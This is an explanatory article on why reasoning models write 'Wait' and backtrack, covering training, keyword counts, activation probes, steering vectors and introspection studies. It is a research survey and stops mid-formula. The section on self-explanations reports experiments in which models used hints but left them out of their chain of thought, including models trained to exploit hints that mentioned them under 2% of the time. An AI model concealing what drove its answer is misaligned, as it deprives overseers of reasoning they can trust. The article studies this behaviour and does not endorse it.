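# Why a reasoning model is about to backtrack: locating and explaining changes of course from internal states

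## Reasoning models, backtracking and the tools for reading activations

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought, in which it works through the problem, before it answers. Partway through, it often writes "Wait" and goes back to check, revise or abandon what it has just written. Researchers call this backtracking. Because the word "Wait" doesn't explain why the model backtracked, some researchers have begun to look for the cause in its activations, the numbers it computes as it writes.

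Language models read and write in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, the software draws one, and the model repeats this with the new token added to the text. A complete response is called a rollout. Because the draw is random, the same question yields different rollouts, and one may backtrack where another carries on.

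### Training

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published a detailed recipe for a reasoning model in January 2025. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from an ordinary language model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and applied reinforcement learning: the model attempts problems many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. For each question the model produced 16 rollouts. A program rewarded a correct final answer, which it could check against a known solution or a set of test cases, and gave a second reward for putting the reasoning inside the required tags. Nothing rewarded the content of the reasoning. If rollout i earns reward rᵢ, training pushes its tokens up or down in proportion to

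Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right rollout scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Whatever the right rollouts have in common becomes more likely, which can include backtracking.

The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, and its responses grew much longer. In one rollout from the middle of training, on an equation with nested square roots, it interrupted its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and began the derivation again. The word "wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek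 took this as a sign that the model had developed a new way of reasoning by itself. The company had also doubled the maximum response length at about step 8,200, so the longer limit may have contributed to the spike.

The "aha moment" soon looked less sudden, because reinforcement learning seems to have amplified a habit that the base model had picked up from its training text. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 maths questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model before any reinforcement learning, and found that it already wrote things like "Wait, I'm overthinking." They also found a flaw in the training formula, which divides each rollout's contribution by its length. A long wrong answer is therefore penalised less per token than a short wrong one, which may explain some of the growth in response length.

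DeepSeek trained the finished model, R1, by first fine-tuning it on a few thousand conversational examples (training it to imitate them), then alternating reinforcement learning with more fine-tuning. DeepSeek also fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples. These "distilled" models had no reinforcement learning of their own and learned to write "Wait" by imitation. Anyone can download them and inspect their activations, so research on backtracking often uses them.

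### Counting backtracks

Definitions of backtracking vary in breadth. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, count any local reconsideration, whether the model retracts a tentative conclusion, revisits an assumption, redoes a derivation or switches approach. The narrower rubric in *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) requires the model to recognise a flaw and change direction, and excludes a "however" that doesn't acknowledge an error. A model that writes "Wait, let me double-check" and then confirms its answer has backtracked in the broad sense but arguably not in the narrow one. The broad definition suits work on activations better, because something in the model also triggers needless checks.

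The cheapest way to count is by keyword. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, use the share of words in a chain of thought that are "wait" or "hmm":

b = (occurrences of "wait" and "hmm") / (total words)

Six such words in a chain of 500 give b = 0.012. The value of b depends on which words are listed, and the lists differ. DeepSeek's had ten words, including "but" and "however". Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, even included "now", "other" and "any", and had to remove "Ohio" by hand because it contains "oh". Liu and colleagues left "wait" off their list because it produced too many false positives, whereas in *From Emergence to Control* (2025) it makes up about 97% of all detections in DeepSeek-R1's output.

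Even a careful keyword list catches phrases that have nothing to do with reconsidering. Liu and colleagues show a response that tries values of k in turn, with the instruction to "increase k and check again" if one fails, so the model is following its plan when it moves to the next value. Lists also miss reconsideration that uses none of the listed words. When Wang and colleagues blocked their keywords, the chains of thought became shorter, but in an example they examined the model still noticed a false root and discarded it.

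The alternative is to have a second language model judge the text. A judge can recognise a reversal that contains no telltale word, but it also makes mistakes. For example, the judge used by Liu and colleagues wrongly identified self-reflection when a model was asked for the greatest multiple of 3 below 500 that is also a multiple of 4. The model had only tried 496, found that 3 does not divide it, and moved on to 492.

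*ReflCtrl* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared the keywords with the judge on 28,413 reasoning steps. The judge accepted 64.8% of the steps the keywords flagged (the precision), and the keywords found 59.0% of the steps the judge flagged (the recall). The two methods agreed on 87.3% of all steps, but a method that never flagged anything would have agreed with the judge on about 83%. Ward and colleagues found precision and recall both near 64%, and then read the sentences themselves. They counted about 83% of the keyword hits as real backtracking and found that the judge had put some genuine cases under labels such as "uncertainty estimation", so part of the disagreement is the judge's error.

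Neither method can find a change that leaves no trace in the text. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a logic puzzle on which the model's internal answer, as estimated by a separate measure, differed from its written reasoning for three steps and then matched it again, with no correction in the text.

### Whether backtracking improves answers

It helps on some tasks and hurts on others, and in current reasoning models the average gain looks small.

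*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) provides the cleanest comparison. It trained pairs of small models from scratch on Sudoku and on CountDown, a game where the player must combine four numbers to reach a target. One model of each pair learned from written-out searches, including dead ends, and the other only from correct solutions. At test time the first searched in one long chain, while the second made many independent attempts and scored if any of them was right. With equal computing power, the backtracking model did worse on CountDown and better on Sudoku. On CountDown it had copied the search order in its training data, including the inefficiencies, and it wrote out steps it could have skipped. Reinforcement learning then raised the backtracking model's score on CountDown to nearly 70%, above the 57% of puzzles that the original search procedure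 could solve. The scoring favours independent attempts, because it assumes that someone can easily pick out the right answer.

When full-sized reasoning models backtrack, they mostly confirm the answer they already have. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) located every candidate answer in the rollouts of eight models and measured the effect of the text after the first one. Over 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged. Similarly, *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) counted five to nine answer proposals per rollout, usually all the same. In *First Try Matters*, reflections that corrected a wrong answer were mostly under 2% of the total. The text after the first candidate used 17% to 48% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. Reflection helped more as training data, since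 models trained on rollouts with more of it improved by about 4 points, nearly all from better first answers.

Much of the evidence that appears to show that changing course harms accuracy is weaker than it looks. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) used a judge to find changes of strategy in more than a million rollouts. Their smallest model was right in 2.6% of rollouts with a change and 16.4% of those without. However, more than four-fifths of the changes came from sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved whether or not it changed strategy. Among rollouts on the same maths problem, the gap was smaller, at about 8 points. Question difficulty also distorts such comparisons. Yan and colleagues found that hard questions draw more reflection than easy ones (37.5% of steps against 25.8%), and that the amount of reflection did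 not predict accuracy among questions of similar difficulty.

The timing of backtracking seems to matter more than the amount. In 6,000 rollouts on AIME problems, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi found that correct rollouts often contained an early, isolated repair, whereas wrong ones backtracked repeatedly in clusters near the end. The type of question matters too, and *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that backtracking hurt on plain factual questions but helped on unfamiliar arithmetic, such as 6 + 3 in base 7. A late "Wait" may well be a symptom of trouble rather than its cause, and counting such words cannot show which it is.

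### Activations and the residual stream

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, processes each token through a stack of layers. It starts with a list of numbers for the token, several thousand of them in a mid-sized model, and every layer adds something to that list. If z is the list on entering a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

z′ = z + attention(z)

z″ = z′ + MLP(z′)

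Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small network inside the layer, processes each token separately. Because each layer adds to the list instead of replacing it, researchers call the running total the residual stream. Its value at one layer for one token is an activation. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by the unembedding matrix, a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This produces logits, scores that the model turns into probabilities for the next token.

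An activation is also a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and much research rests on the guess that some properties correspond to directions in that space. The simplest way to find such a direction is a difference of means, which averages the activations from places where the property is present, does the same for places where it is absent, and subtracts one average from the other. A small example is a model whose activations have only two numbers each, recorded just before six sentences.

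| What the model wrote next | Activations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A backtracking sentence | (4, 2), (5, 4), (3, 3) | (4, 3) |
| An ordinary sentence | (1, 1), (2, 3), (0, 2) | (1, 2) |

The difference is v = (4, 3) − (1, 2) = (3, 1). Ward and colleagues instead subtract the average of all the examples, here (2.5, 2.5), which gives (1.5, 0.5), the same direction at half the length. Either way, errors in the labels affect the result. If a keyword list also flags ordinary uses of "but", the direction will partly represent those uses. Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders avoid this problem by learning directions, called features, without labels.

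The logit lens gives a quick idea of what a direction might mean by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, as though no layers remained. If the unembedding row for "Wait" were (2, −1), the direction v = (3, 1) would add 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5 to that token's score, and v might be little more than a signal to write the word. If the row were (−1, 3), the sum would be 0, and any effect of v on "Wait" would have to pass through later layers. The logit lens is least reliable in early layers, where most of the computation has yet to happen.

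### Reading and intervening

A probe uses activations to predict a property. The toy direction can serve as a probe if we score each new activation by its dot product with the direction and check whether the score is above a cut-off. The two averages score 15 and 5, so a natural cut-off is 10, which classifies all six examples correctly. A new activation of (2, 2) scores 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8, which is below the cut-off, so the probe predicts an ordinary sentence. In practice, researchers often fit the weights and the cut-off to labelled examples by logistic regression. They commonly report the AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yan and colleagues trained a probe on directions for reflection to predict whether the final answer was right. Its AUROC was 0.85 for one distilled model but 0.56, hardly better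 than guessing, for QwQ-32B.

The probe leaves the activation at (2, 2), and the model writes what it would have written anyway. Steering changes the activation. Adding half of v gives

(2, 2) + 0.5 × (3, 1) = (3.5, 2.5)

and the model continues from there. The probe's score is now 13, but that is only arithmetic, since adding v always raises the score along v. The experiment lies in whether the model then backtracks more often. Subtracting v should make it backtrack less.

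Steering can change more than the behavior it targets. When Yan and colleagues steered two distilled Qwen models strongly away from reflection, reflective text shrank by 75% to 85%, and the rest of the reasoning by 34% to 44%. Adding a direction at every token can also push the model's internal states far from those that occurred in training, so they added their direction only at the start of each reasoning step.

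A probe that predicts backtracking can't necessarily be used to steer it. The probe may detect something that accompanies backtracking, such as the difficulty of the question, but that later layers don't use to choose the next sentence. Conversely, Ward and colleagues found a direction that reliably produced backtracking when they added it, but its strength in the model's unmodified activations poorly predicted when the model would backtrack.

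## What is being asked when we ask why a model is about to backtrack

Partway through an arithmetic problem, the open-weight reasoning model Qwen 3 32B correctly wrote that −3980 − 26 "equals −4006" and added, "So the final result should be −4006." Its next sentence was "Wait, but let me verify the last step again." The example comes from *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a research post that collected such changes of course from 2,000 rollouts and focused on those where the earlier text doesn't make it obvious what the model will go back to.

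The sentence before the "Wait" is an answer proposal, meaning that it states a candidate answer at which the model could plausibly stop. Ending the reasoning there is called commitment. Because the software draws each token at random, this rollout backtracked instead of committing partly by luck, and no explanation can account for that part. An explanation can account for the probability of backtracking. Suppose we draw 100 fresh continuations from the full stop after −4006, and 40 of them backtrack. We then want to know why 40 backtracked and not 5, and a good explanation names something that would have changed the number if it had been different.

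### Four kinds of reason

The model may be about to backtrack because it made a mistake earlier. The last subtraction is right, so the mistake would have to come before it, such as a lost minus sign in the steps leading to −3980. Checking the arithmetic can find a mistake but can't show that it causes the backtracking, because the model might have backtracked anyway. To test this, we can correct the mistake, leave the rest of the text unchanged and draw another 100 continuations. If the number that backtrack falls from 40 to 10, the mistake was a cause. If it stays at 40, or if the earlier working contains no mistake, this explanation is wrong.

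Another possible reason is that the model has low confidence in −4006, even though it is right. If so, confidence measured before the "Wait" should be lower at proposals that lead to backtracking than at proposals that lead to commitment. The comparison has to be between rollouts on the same problem, since a hard problem could lower confidence and also prompt more checking, without the low confidence causing the checking. Raising confidence by steering should also make the model commit more often. If the model backtracks just as much when its confidence is high, low confidence isn't the reason.

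Models can act on an external signal of doubt. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) inserted such signals into models' reasoning and counted how often they reconsidered. Between conditions, the rate rose from 3.8% to 46.7% in a Qwen model and from 17.3% to 92.3% in a Llama model. Some of the prompts also contained instructions about re-examining errors, which may explain part of the increase. The paper also reports that models fail to monitor themselves while they work, so it remains unclear whether they have an internal signal with the same effect.

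A model's "confidence" can track its accuracy or its consistency, meaning how strongly its answers concentrate on one option. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models to predict, before answering a factual question, whether they would get it right. The predictions tracked accuracy on questions close to the training data, but consistency in other domains. A model that would write the same wrong sum in 99 out of 100 samples is confident in the second sense, so its confidence is no reason for it to backtrack.

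The model may instead be checking its work out of habit. Reinforcement learning rewarded whole rollouts, and if the successful ones tended to include a check after a phrase like "the final result should be", the phrase alone may now be enough to trigger one. If so, the model should check even sums it never gets wrong, and its checking should depend more on the wording than on the mathematics. If the backtracking rate still varies with the difficulty or correctness of the sum when the wording is fixed, habit is at most a partial explanation.

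Some evidence suggests that wording matters. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) had another language model paraphrase the first part of a chain of thought, keeping the content, and then let the original model continue. The share of sentences expressing doubt fell from about 15.3% normally to 6.8% in the paraphrased part, and stayed low, at 7.6%, in the original model's continuation. When the paraphrase covered only the first tenth of the reasoning, four of five models wrote chains about 60% shorter and got more answers wrong. The hedges that the paraphrase removed may have carried information about which steps were shaky, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of habit.

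A slip, low confidence and habit can all contribute to the same backtrack, and none of them determines what the model will check. It might redo −3980 − 26 or go back to a bracket ten lines earlier. People who ask why a model is about to backtrack often want to know which step it will check. We can read the continuations to see whether that was already determined when the model wrote the full stop. If 35 of the 40 backtracks redo the subtraction, it mostly was. If they are scattered over the whole problem, it was still open, and a method that predicts the subtraction with high confidence is right only by luck.

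For the −4006 turn, habit seems to me too strong a conclusion to draw from one rollout, but it is the best bet.

The subtraction is easy for a model of this size, and Kang and colleagues found that over 90% of reflections leave the answer unchanged. The answer will probably stay the same here too, unless the model made a mistake earlier in its reasoning.

### Whether the sentence after "Wait" gives the reason

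An explanation can come from a reader of the text, from the model itself, or from a method that reads activations. A reader, whether a person or another language model, can check every line of the arithmetic but has only what the model wrote. Here the reader would find the subtraction correct and probably guess that the model is double-checking. The model can give its own explanation, either in the sentence after "Wait" or when someone asks. A method that reads activations can detect things the model never writes, but someone then has to interpret the numbers.

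The sentence a model writes after "Wait" may not state the true reason it backtracked. For example, "let me verify the last step again" describes what the model will check, but not why. The model also writes that sentence after it has sampled "Wait", and has to continue in a way that fits the word, whatever made the word likely. Treating the sentence as the true reason is convenient because the easiest way to grade any explanation is to compare it with what the model writes next.

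Von Recum and colleagues disrupted chains of thought on logic problems and then added "Wait" by hand. The researchers caused the "Wait", so nothing the model wrote afterwards could be the true reason for it. The word still helped when the disruption was an unrelated passage early in the reasoning, and the share of problems on which the model usually recovered rose by 20.5 percentage points. When the disruption was a wrong step or a false fact, the share rose by about one point at most. A sentence that follows "Wait" can therefore help the model recover without explaining what caused the "Wait".

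Sometimes the sentence does fit the cause. When the same researchers inserted a paragraph about slavery and the US Constitution into a puzzle about a two-digit number, the model wrote, "Wait, hold on, that's about slavery and the Civil War", and returned to the puzzle. The cause was obvious in the text. For a turn like −4006, where nothing in the last step is wrong, the sentence is decent evidence of what the model will check but weak evidence of why it will check it.

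The best-known test of whether models report what influenced them uses hints instead of backtracks. In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions, some with a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. The researchers kept the cases where the model had used the hint and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39%. The chains that left it out were longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. In a second experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to do so in over 99% of cases but, in most test settings, mentioned the hints in under 2%.

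Anthropic acknowledges that those questions were easy enough for the models to use the hint without a chain of thought. When a model has to write out a calculation to reach its answer, the chain of thought is less likely to omit what the answer depends on. The figures are also getting old. Young (2026) repeated the design on 12 open-weight models in *Lie to Me* and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, with a recent DeepSeek model at the top. Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 well-known findings about language models on newer models in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, and found that 44% had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened. The hint studies still show that a chain of thought can leave out a cause, but their finding that it does so three times out of four may not hold for other models.

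Self-explanations can also carry information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an outside model predict its other answers. In every model family tested, the model's own explanations helped more than those of a different model that had given the same answer. They might help by correctly describing a general tendency, though, which doesn't require identifying what caused one particular "Wait".

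### Asking the model about its own computation

If models don't reliably volunteer their reasons, training might teach them to. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used experiments to establish what was going on inside a model, then trained language models to predict the results. The models had to predict which inputs activate a given direction, how the output changes if one activation is replaced, and how the answer changes if part of the input is removed.

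The last type is closest to a "why" question. The researchers ran Qwen3-8B on a multiple-choice question with and without an added hint, so they knew whether the hint had changed the answer. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B and a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict the outcome.

| Who predicts the effect of removing the hint from Qwen3-8B's input | Fully correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 83.4% |
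| Llama-3.1-8B, after training | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, without training | 8.9% |

Li and colleagues take the gap between the first two rows as evidence of privileged access, meaning a model can learn to explain its own computations better than another model can. Without training, Qwen predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although the hint mattered in about half the cases.

Another explanation for the gap is that a copy of Qwen can work out what Qwen would answer without the hint by more or less answering the question itself, which requires no access to its own internals. The results on directions raise a similar doubt. When the task was to describe whole activations from Llama-3.1-8B, a trained copy scored 49.7 out of 100 and Qwen3-8B only 21.1, but the older Llama-3-8B scored 49.3. The advantage seems to come from having similar activations, which a closely related model also has. This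 hardly matters for explaining backtracking, since a trained copy would be useful either way. But the claim that the model knows its own reasons is stronger than these results support.

Research on introspection tests that claim directly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added the direction for a known concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Because the researcher chose the concept, the correct answer was known. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 could sometimes detect and name the concept, but Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

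Other researchers have questioned whether even the successes show introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found that models couldn't reliably tell tampering with their activations from manipulation of their input, so the models may just be detecting that something is odd. In another task, models predicted labels derived from their own internal states, but simple classifiers given only the input did equally well. A model's answers can also understate what its activations contain. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel et al., 2026) studied a Qwen 32B model whose text output denied any injection, while the logit lens showed clear signs of detection that faded in the last layers. Giving the model accurate information about introspection raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false alarms.

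In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller reviewed a year of this work and reran the existing experiments on a wide range of models. He tested how much of the results he could explain without assuming introspection, for instance by models' trained tendency to deny having mental states. He concluded that the results are "fairly messy" and that such factors can account for much of what looked like self-knowledge in open-weight models. The strongest proprietary models may be different, but he thinks it is up to researchers with access to them to show it.

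So if we stopped Qwen after −4006 and asked why it was about to check, we would have little reason to trust the answer over a guess by another model with the same transcript. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, by Song, Lederman and colleagues, defines a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same amount of computation or less. Models can fail that test even on simple facts about themselves. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that Song and colleagues found models predict their own temperature, a setting for how random their draws are, no better than they predict other models' temperatures.

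### What a good explanation has to do

The comparison with an outsider is just as useful for judging methods that read activations. Suppose one such method produces the explanation "the model is uncertain about its calculations." This fits the −4006 turn, but it fits nearly every other backtrack in a maths problem too, so it isn't specific. It is also hard to falsify, because almost anything the model did next would be compatible with it.

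A better explanation is "The model is about to redo −3980 − 26 because it may have mishandled the sign." It would be wrong if most continuations went back to an earlier bracket, or if removing the doubt about the sign left the backtracking rate unchanged. A good explanation must also change when the cause changes. If we edit the earlier working so that the model goes back for a different reason, and a method still gives the sign as the reason, then the method was not tracking the cause before the edit either.

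Finally, the explanation should be more informative than the text. This requirement needs some care, because in one sense activations contain nothing new. If x₁, …, xₜ are the tokens so far, the activation at the latest one is

h = f(x₁, …, xₜ)

where f is the model's own fixed computation. Someone with the text, the weights and enough time could calculate every activation. What matters is whether the method finds the reason when a capable reader with the same text, and a comparable amount of effort, does not. If a method is right about 30 turns out of 100 and a text-only baseline is right about 28 of the same turns, reading the activations has bought very little.

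The amount of text the baseline gets can determine whether a method beats it. A reader given only "−4006." has almost nothing to go on, while one given the whole problem can redo the sum. If the method beats the reader with only "−4006.", that shows the activations carry information from outside those few tokens, which we already know because attention puts it there. Beating a reader who has the whole problem is much better evidence that the method has found something a reader would miss.

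A method can seem to explain a backtrack when it is only recovering nearby words from the activations and reasoning from those words. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* calls this text inversion. It is possible because activations carry much information about nearby words. If the text before a "Wait" mentions modular arithmetic and the method answers that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic, the answer may be correct, but we could have reached it more easily by reading the text. In the running example, the activation at "−4006." probably contains traces of "−3980 − 26". A method that recovers them could guess that the model will recheck the subtraction without detecting doubt or an intention to check.

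Text inversion is a risk for every method that reads activations. For example, a probe for low confidence might be responding to the words "should be" instead. The risk is greatest for activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, because much of their training consists of identifying nearby words. The post's experiments with activation oracles on turns like this one gave mostly negative results.

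### Planting an error to know the cause

Nobody knows for certain why Qwen wrote "Wait" after −4006, so that example is a poor test for any method. Researchers can instead create a cause by putting an error into a chain of thought. They then let the model continue and check whether the explanation identifies the error.

Von Recum and colleagues did the first part of this on a large scale, but did not test explanations. They used 600 maths, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all nine of their models could solve. They cut each model's own chain of thought at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and altered it in one of seven ways. Some types of edit were harmful, such as a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact, others added noise, and two were meant to be harmless. The model then wrote eight continuations from each edited chain. A language model classified the next 20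 sentences as expressing doubt or not, and agreed closely with human raters.

Doubt jumped right after the edits, except after the paraphrases, and returned to normal within about five sentences. In the two-digit puzzle, the invented fact was that multiplying any two-digit number by 9 gives 10 less than putting a 5 in front of it. The model replied, "Wait, no, that's not quite right", and went back to the actual equation. A good explanation of this change would have to include the false multiplication rule, and we can check whether it does.

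But the model also wrote "Wait" when nothing was wrong. One harmless edit inserted a correct step written by a different language model: putting 5 in front of the number means adding 500. The model's response began, "Wait, actually, that's correct", and confirmed the step with an example. An unfamiliar passage seems to be enough to prompt a check. So if we plant an error and the model backtracks, it may be responding to the error or just to a step it would not have written.

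The experiment contains a good control for this, since the same outside model wrote both the correct steps and the wrong ones. Comparing the two separates the error from the unfamiliar style, and the correct steps did produce the smaller rise in doubt. Chance needs a control too. If a model backtracks in 15 continuations out of 100 after a correct step and in 45 after a wrong one, roughly 15 of the 45 would have happened anyway, and the error accounts for about

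(45 − 15) / 45 = two-thirds

of them. A method that blamed the error every time would be wrong about the remaining third.

Models don't always respond to planted errors. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserted errors into chains of thought and found that models sometimes bypass them, and that task difficulty affects how much the written reasoning matters. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* introduced new mistakes into the working before a backtrack, but after many of these edits the model either didn't backtrack or did so for an unrelated reason. Researchers therefore have to draw continuations with and without the error, and confirm that the error causes the backtrack, before using an edited rollout to grade an explanation.

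## A direction from the base model that makes its reasoning version backtrack

Researchers can induce backtracking by steering, which means adding a direction to the model's internal activations, instead of planting an error in the text. Even if adding a direction makes the model backtrack, that direction may play little part in the backtracks that happen without steering.

### Directions for kinds of reasoning

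*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) looked for a separate direction for each of several reasoning behaviors. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues read 100 chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 and 100 answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, and chose six labels: restating the task, deduction, recalling facts, testing examples, expressing uncertainty and backtracking. They then gave distilled models 500 tasks and had GPT-4o divide the responses into labelled stretches. One task was a riddle about something that has cities but no houses. The model had been looking for a real city when it wrote "Wait, perhaps it refers to something that displays cities", which GPT-4o labelled as backtracking.

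The instructions to GPT-4o define backtracking as a decision to change approach. The −4006 turn might not qualify, since the model rechecks its last step without changing its approach.

For each behavior, the researchers computed a difference of means between the labelled stretches, including the token just before each one, and the whole dataset. They had to do this separately at every layer and then choose the best one. To choose, they estimated how much adding the vector u at a given layer would change the model's next-token prediction:

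change ≈ u · g

where g is the gradient, the rate at which the prediction changes as each number in the activation changes. This avoids rerunning the model for every candidate. It favoured the middle layers, such as layer 12 of the 32 in the distilled Llama model. The researchers ignored the earliest Llama layers, where the vectors resembled the model's representations of particular tokens.

On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking vector increased the share of backtracking text and subtracting it reduced that share, both in the Llama model and in two distilled Qwen models. The vectors for backtracking and uncertainty overlapped moderately. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that models often express uncertainty before they change course, but labelling errors could produce the same overlap, since GPT-4o sometimes labels real backtracks as uncertainty.

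The averages also include activations from the backtracking text itself. The vector must therefore partly represent the model's state partway through writing "Wait, perhaps it refers to", which may have little to do with why it wrote "Wait".

### A vector from the sentence before

Ward and colleagues avoided this by taking activations from before the backtrack. They generated 300 prompts in ten categories with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B answer them, and asked GPT-4o to label the backtracking sentences. Their vector is

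v = MeanAct(D₊) − MeanAct(D)

where D holds the chosen token positions from all the rollouts and D₊ only those linked to backtracking. MeanAct averages the activations within each rollout and then across rollouts:

MeanAct(D) = (1/|D|) Σᵢ (1/|Sᵢ|) Σₛ Aᵢ[s]

Here Sᵢ is the set of chosen positions in rollout i, and Aᵢ[s] is the activation at position s. A rollout with ten backtracks therefore counts no more than a rollout with one.

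The researchers tried many positions, and the vectors that steered best came from about 13 to 8 tokens before the backtracking sentence. These worked better than vectors from the backtracking sentence itself. The window usually covers the beginning of the previous sentence. In the −4006 example it would fall somewhere around "So the final result", before the model has written the answer it is about to check. So whatever the vector represents is often present before there is a complete proposed answer to doubt. The best layer was about the tenth.

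The distilled model was made from the base model Llama-3.1-8B, and Ward and colleagues wanted to know whether the direction already existed in the base model. They ran the base model on the same rollouts, recorded its activations at the same positions, and computed a second vector. They then added each vector to each model as it generated text.

| Source of the vector | Added to the base model | Added to the distilled model |
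|---|---|---|
| Base model | No backtracking | Much more backtracking |
| Distilled model | No backtracking | Much more backtracking |

The base-model vector worked about as well on the distilled model as the distilled model's own vector did. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to 0.

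Some similarity between the vectors is expected, because the researchers computed both from the same text with the same labels, and fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights. The steering results are stronger evidence. Something in the base model's representation of these sentences is enough to make the distilled model backtrack, but it doesn't have the same effect on the base model. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represented some concept, and that fine-tuning "repurposed" it as a trigger for backtracking.

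### Simpler explanations

The backtracking vector had a much larger effect on whether the model wrote "Wait" than other changes to the activations did. To test whether any disturbance would work, Ward and colleagues tried adding the average activation, adding random noise, scaling up the existing activation, and adding vectors for deduction and for restating the problem.

However, random noise also produced some extra "Wait"s, and the text stayed coherent. The researchers didn't explain why. Noise may make the reasoning slightly worse, and the model may then react to what it has just written. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found something similar in ordinary chat models when they steered them towards irrelevant topics in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. Steered Llama-3.3-70B stopped, restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of responses, with phrases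 like "wait, that's not right", while unsteered models never restarted. When an unsteered model was given an off-topic opening, it corrected itself 7% to 13.5% of the time, so the bad text alone can prompt a correction. Nobody has shown that this explains the noise result in the distilled model. If it does, some of the backtracking vector's effect might also come from making the reasoning worse.

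Ward and colleagues also used the logit lens to test whether the vector merely raises the score of the word "Wait", averaging the result over all tokens that contain "wait" or "but". The base-model vector from layer 10 gave these tokens no significant boost. Vectors from later layers did boost them, but were worse at steering. The logit lens works poorly in early layers, but that matters little here because the test only measures what the vector adds directly to the scores. If the vector simply promoted "Wait", it should also have made the base model write the word, which it did not.

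So the effect has to pass through the later layers of the distilled model. *From Emergence to Control* reports a similar result for a distilled Qwen model, where the reflection vectors differed substantially from the model's representation of "wait".

The main outcome measure is still a count of keywords, which becomes less accurate under strong steering. At the two highest strengths that Ward and colleagues checked, the keyword's precision against GPT-4o's labels fell from 63% to 48%, which suggests that strong steering adds "Wait"s faster than it adds actual changes of course.

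### What reasoning training adds

The word "repurposed" implies that the base model has the signal but lacks the response. Other experiments suggest that the response isn't always missing. *From Emergence to Control* gave a base Qwen model the reasoning that a distilled model had written just before a reflection. The base model then reflected in 18.6% of cases, compared with 0.6% when it wrote its own reasoning. Strengthening the reflection vector also raised the 7B base model's accuracy on 500 maths problems from about 45% to 57% and doubled the length of its responses. Those measurements don't show that the extra text was backtracking. The method also amplified whatever amount of the direction was already present, whereas Ward and colleagues added a fixed amount. Still, a base model's failure to backtrack under one kind of steering doesn't prove that it can't backtrack at all.

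In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) made the broader claim that base models can already carry out the steps of good reasoning, and that training mainly teaches them when to use each one. They tested this with a hybrid of two models. The base model writes the text, and the reasoning model processes the same text as it is written. A small sparse autoencoder on the reasoning model's activations identifies which kind of step should come next, such as a calculation or a check. The system then adds the matching vector to the base model's activations.

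The researchers measured how much of the accuracy gap between the two models the hybrid closed:

gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

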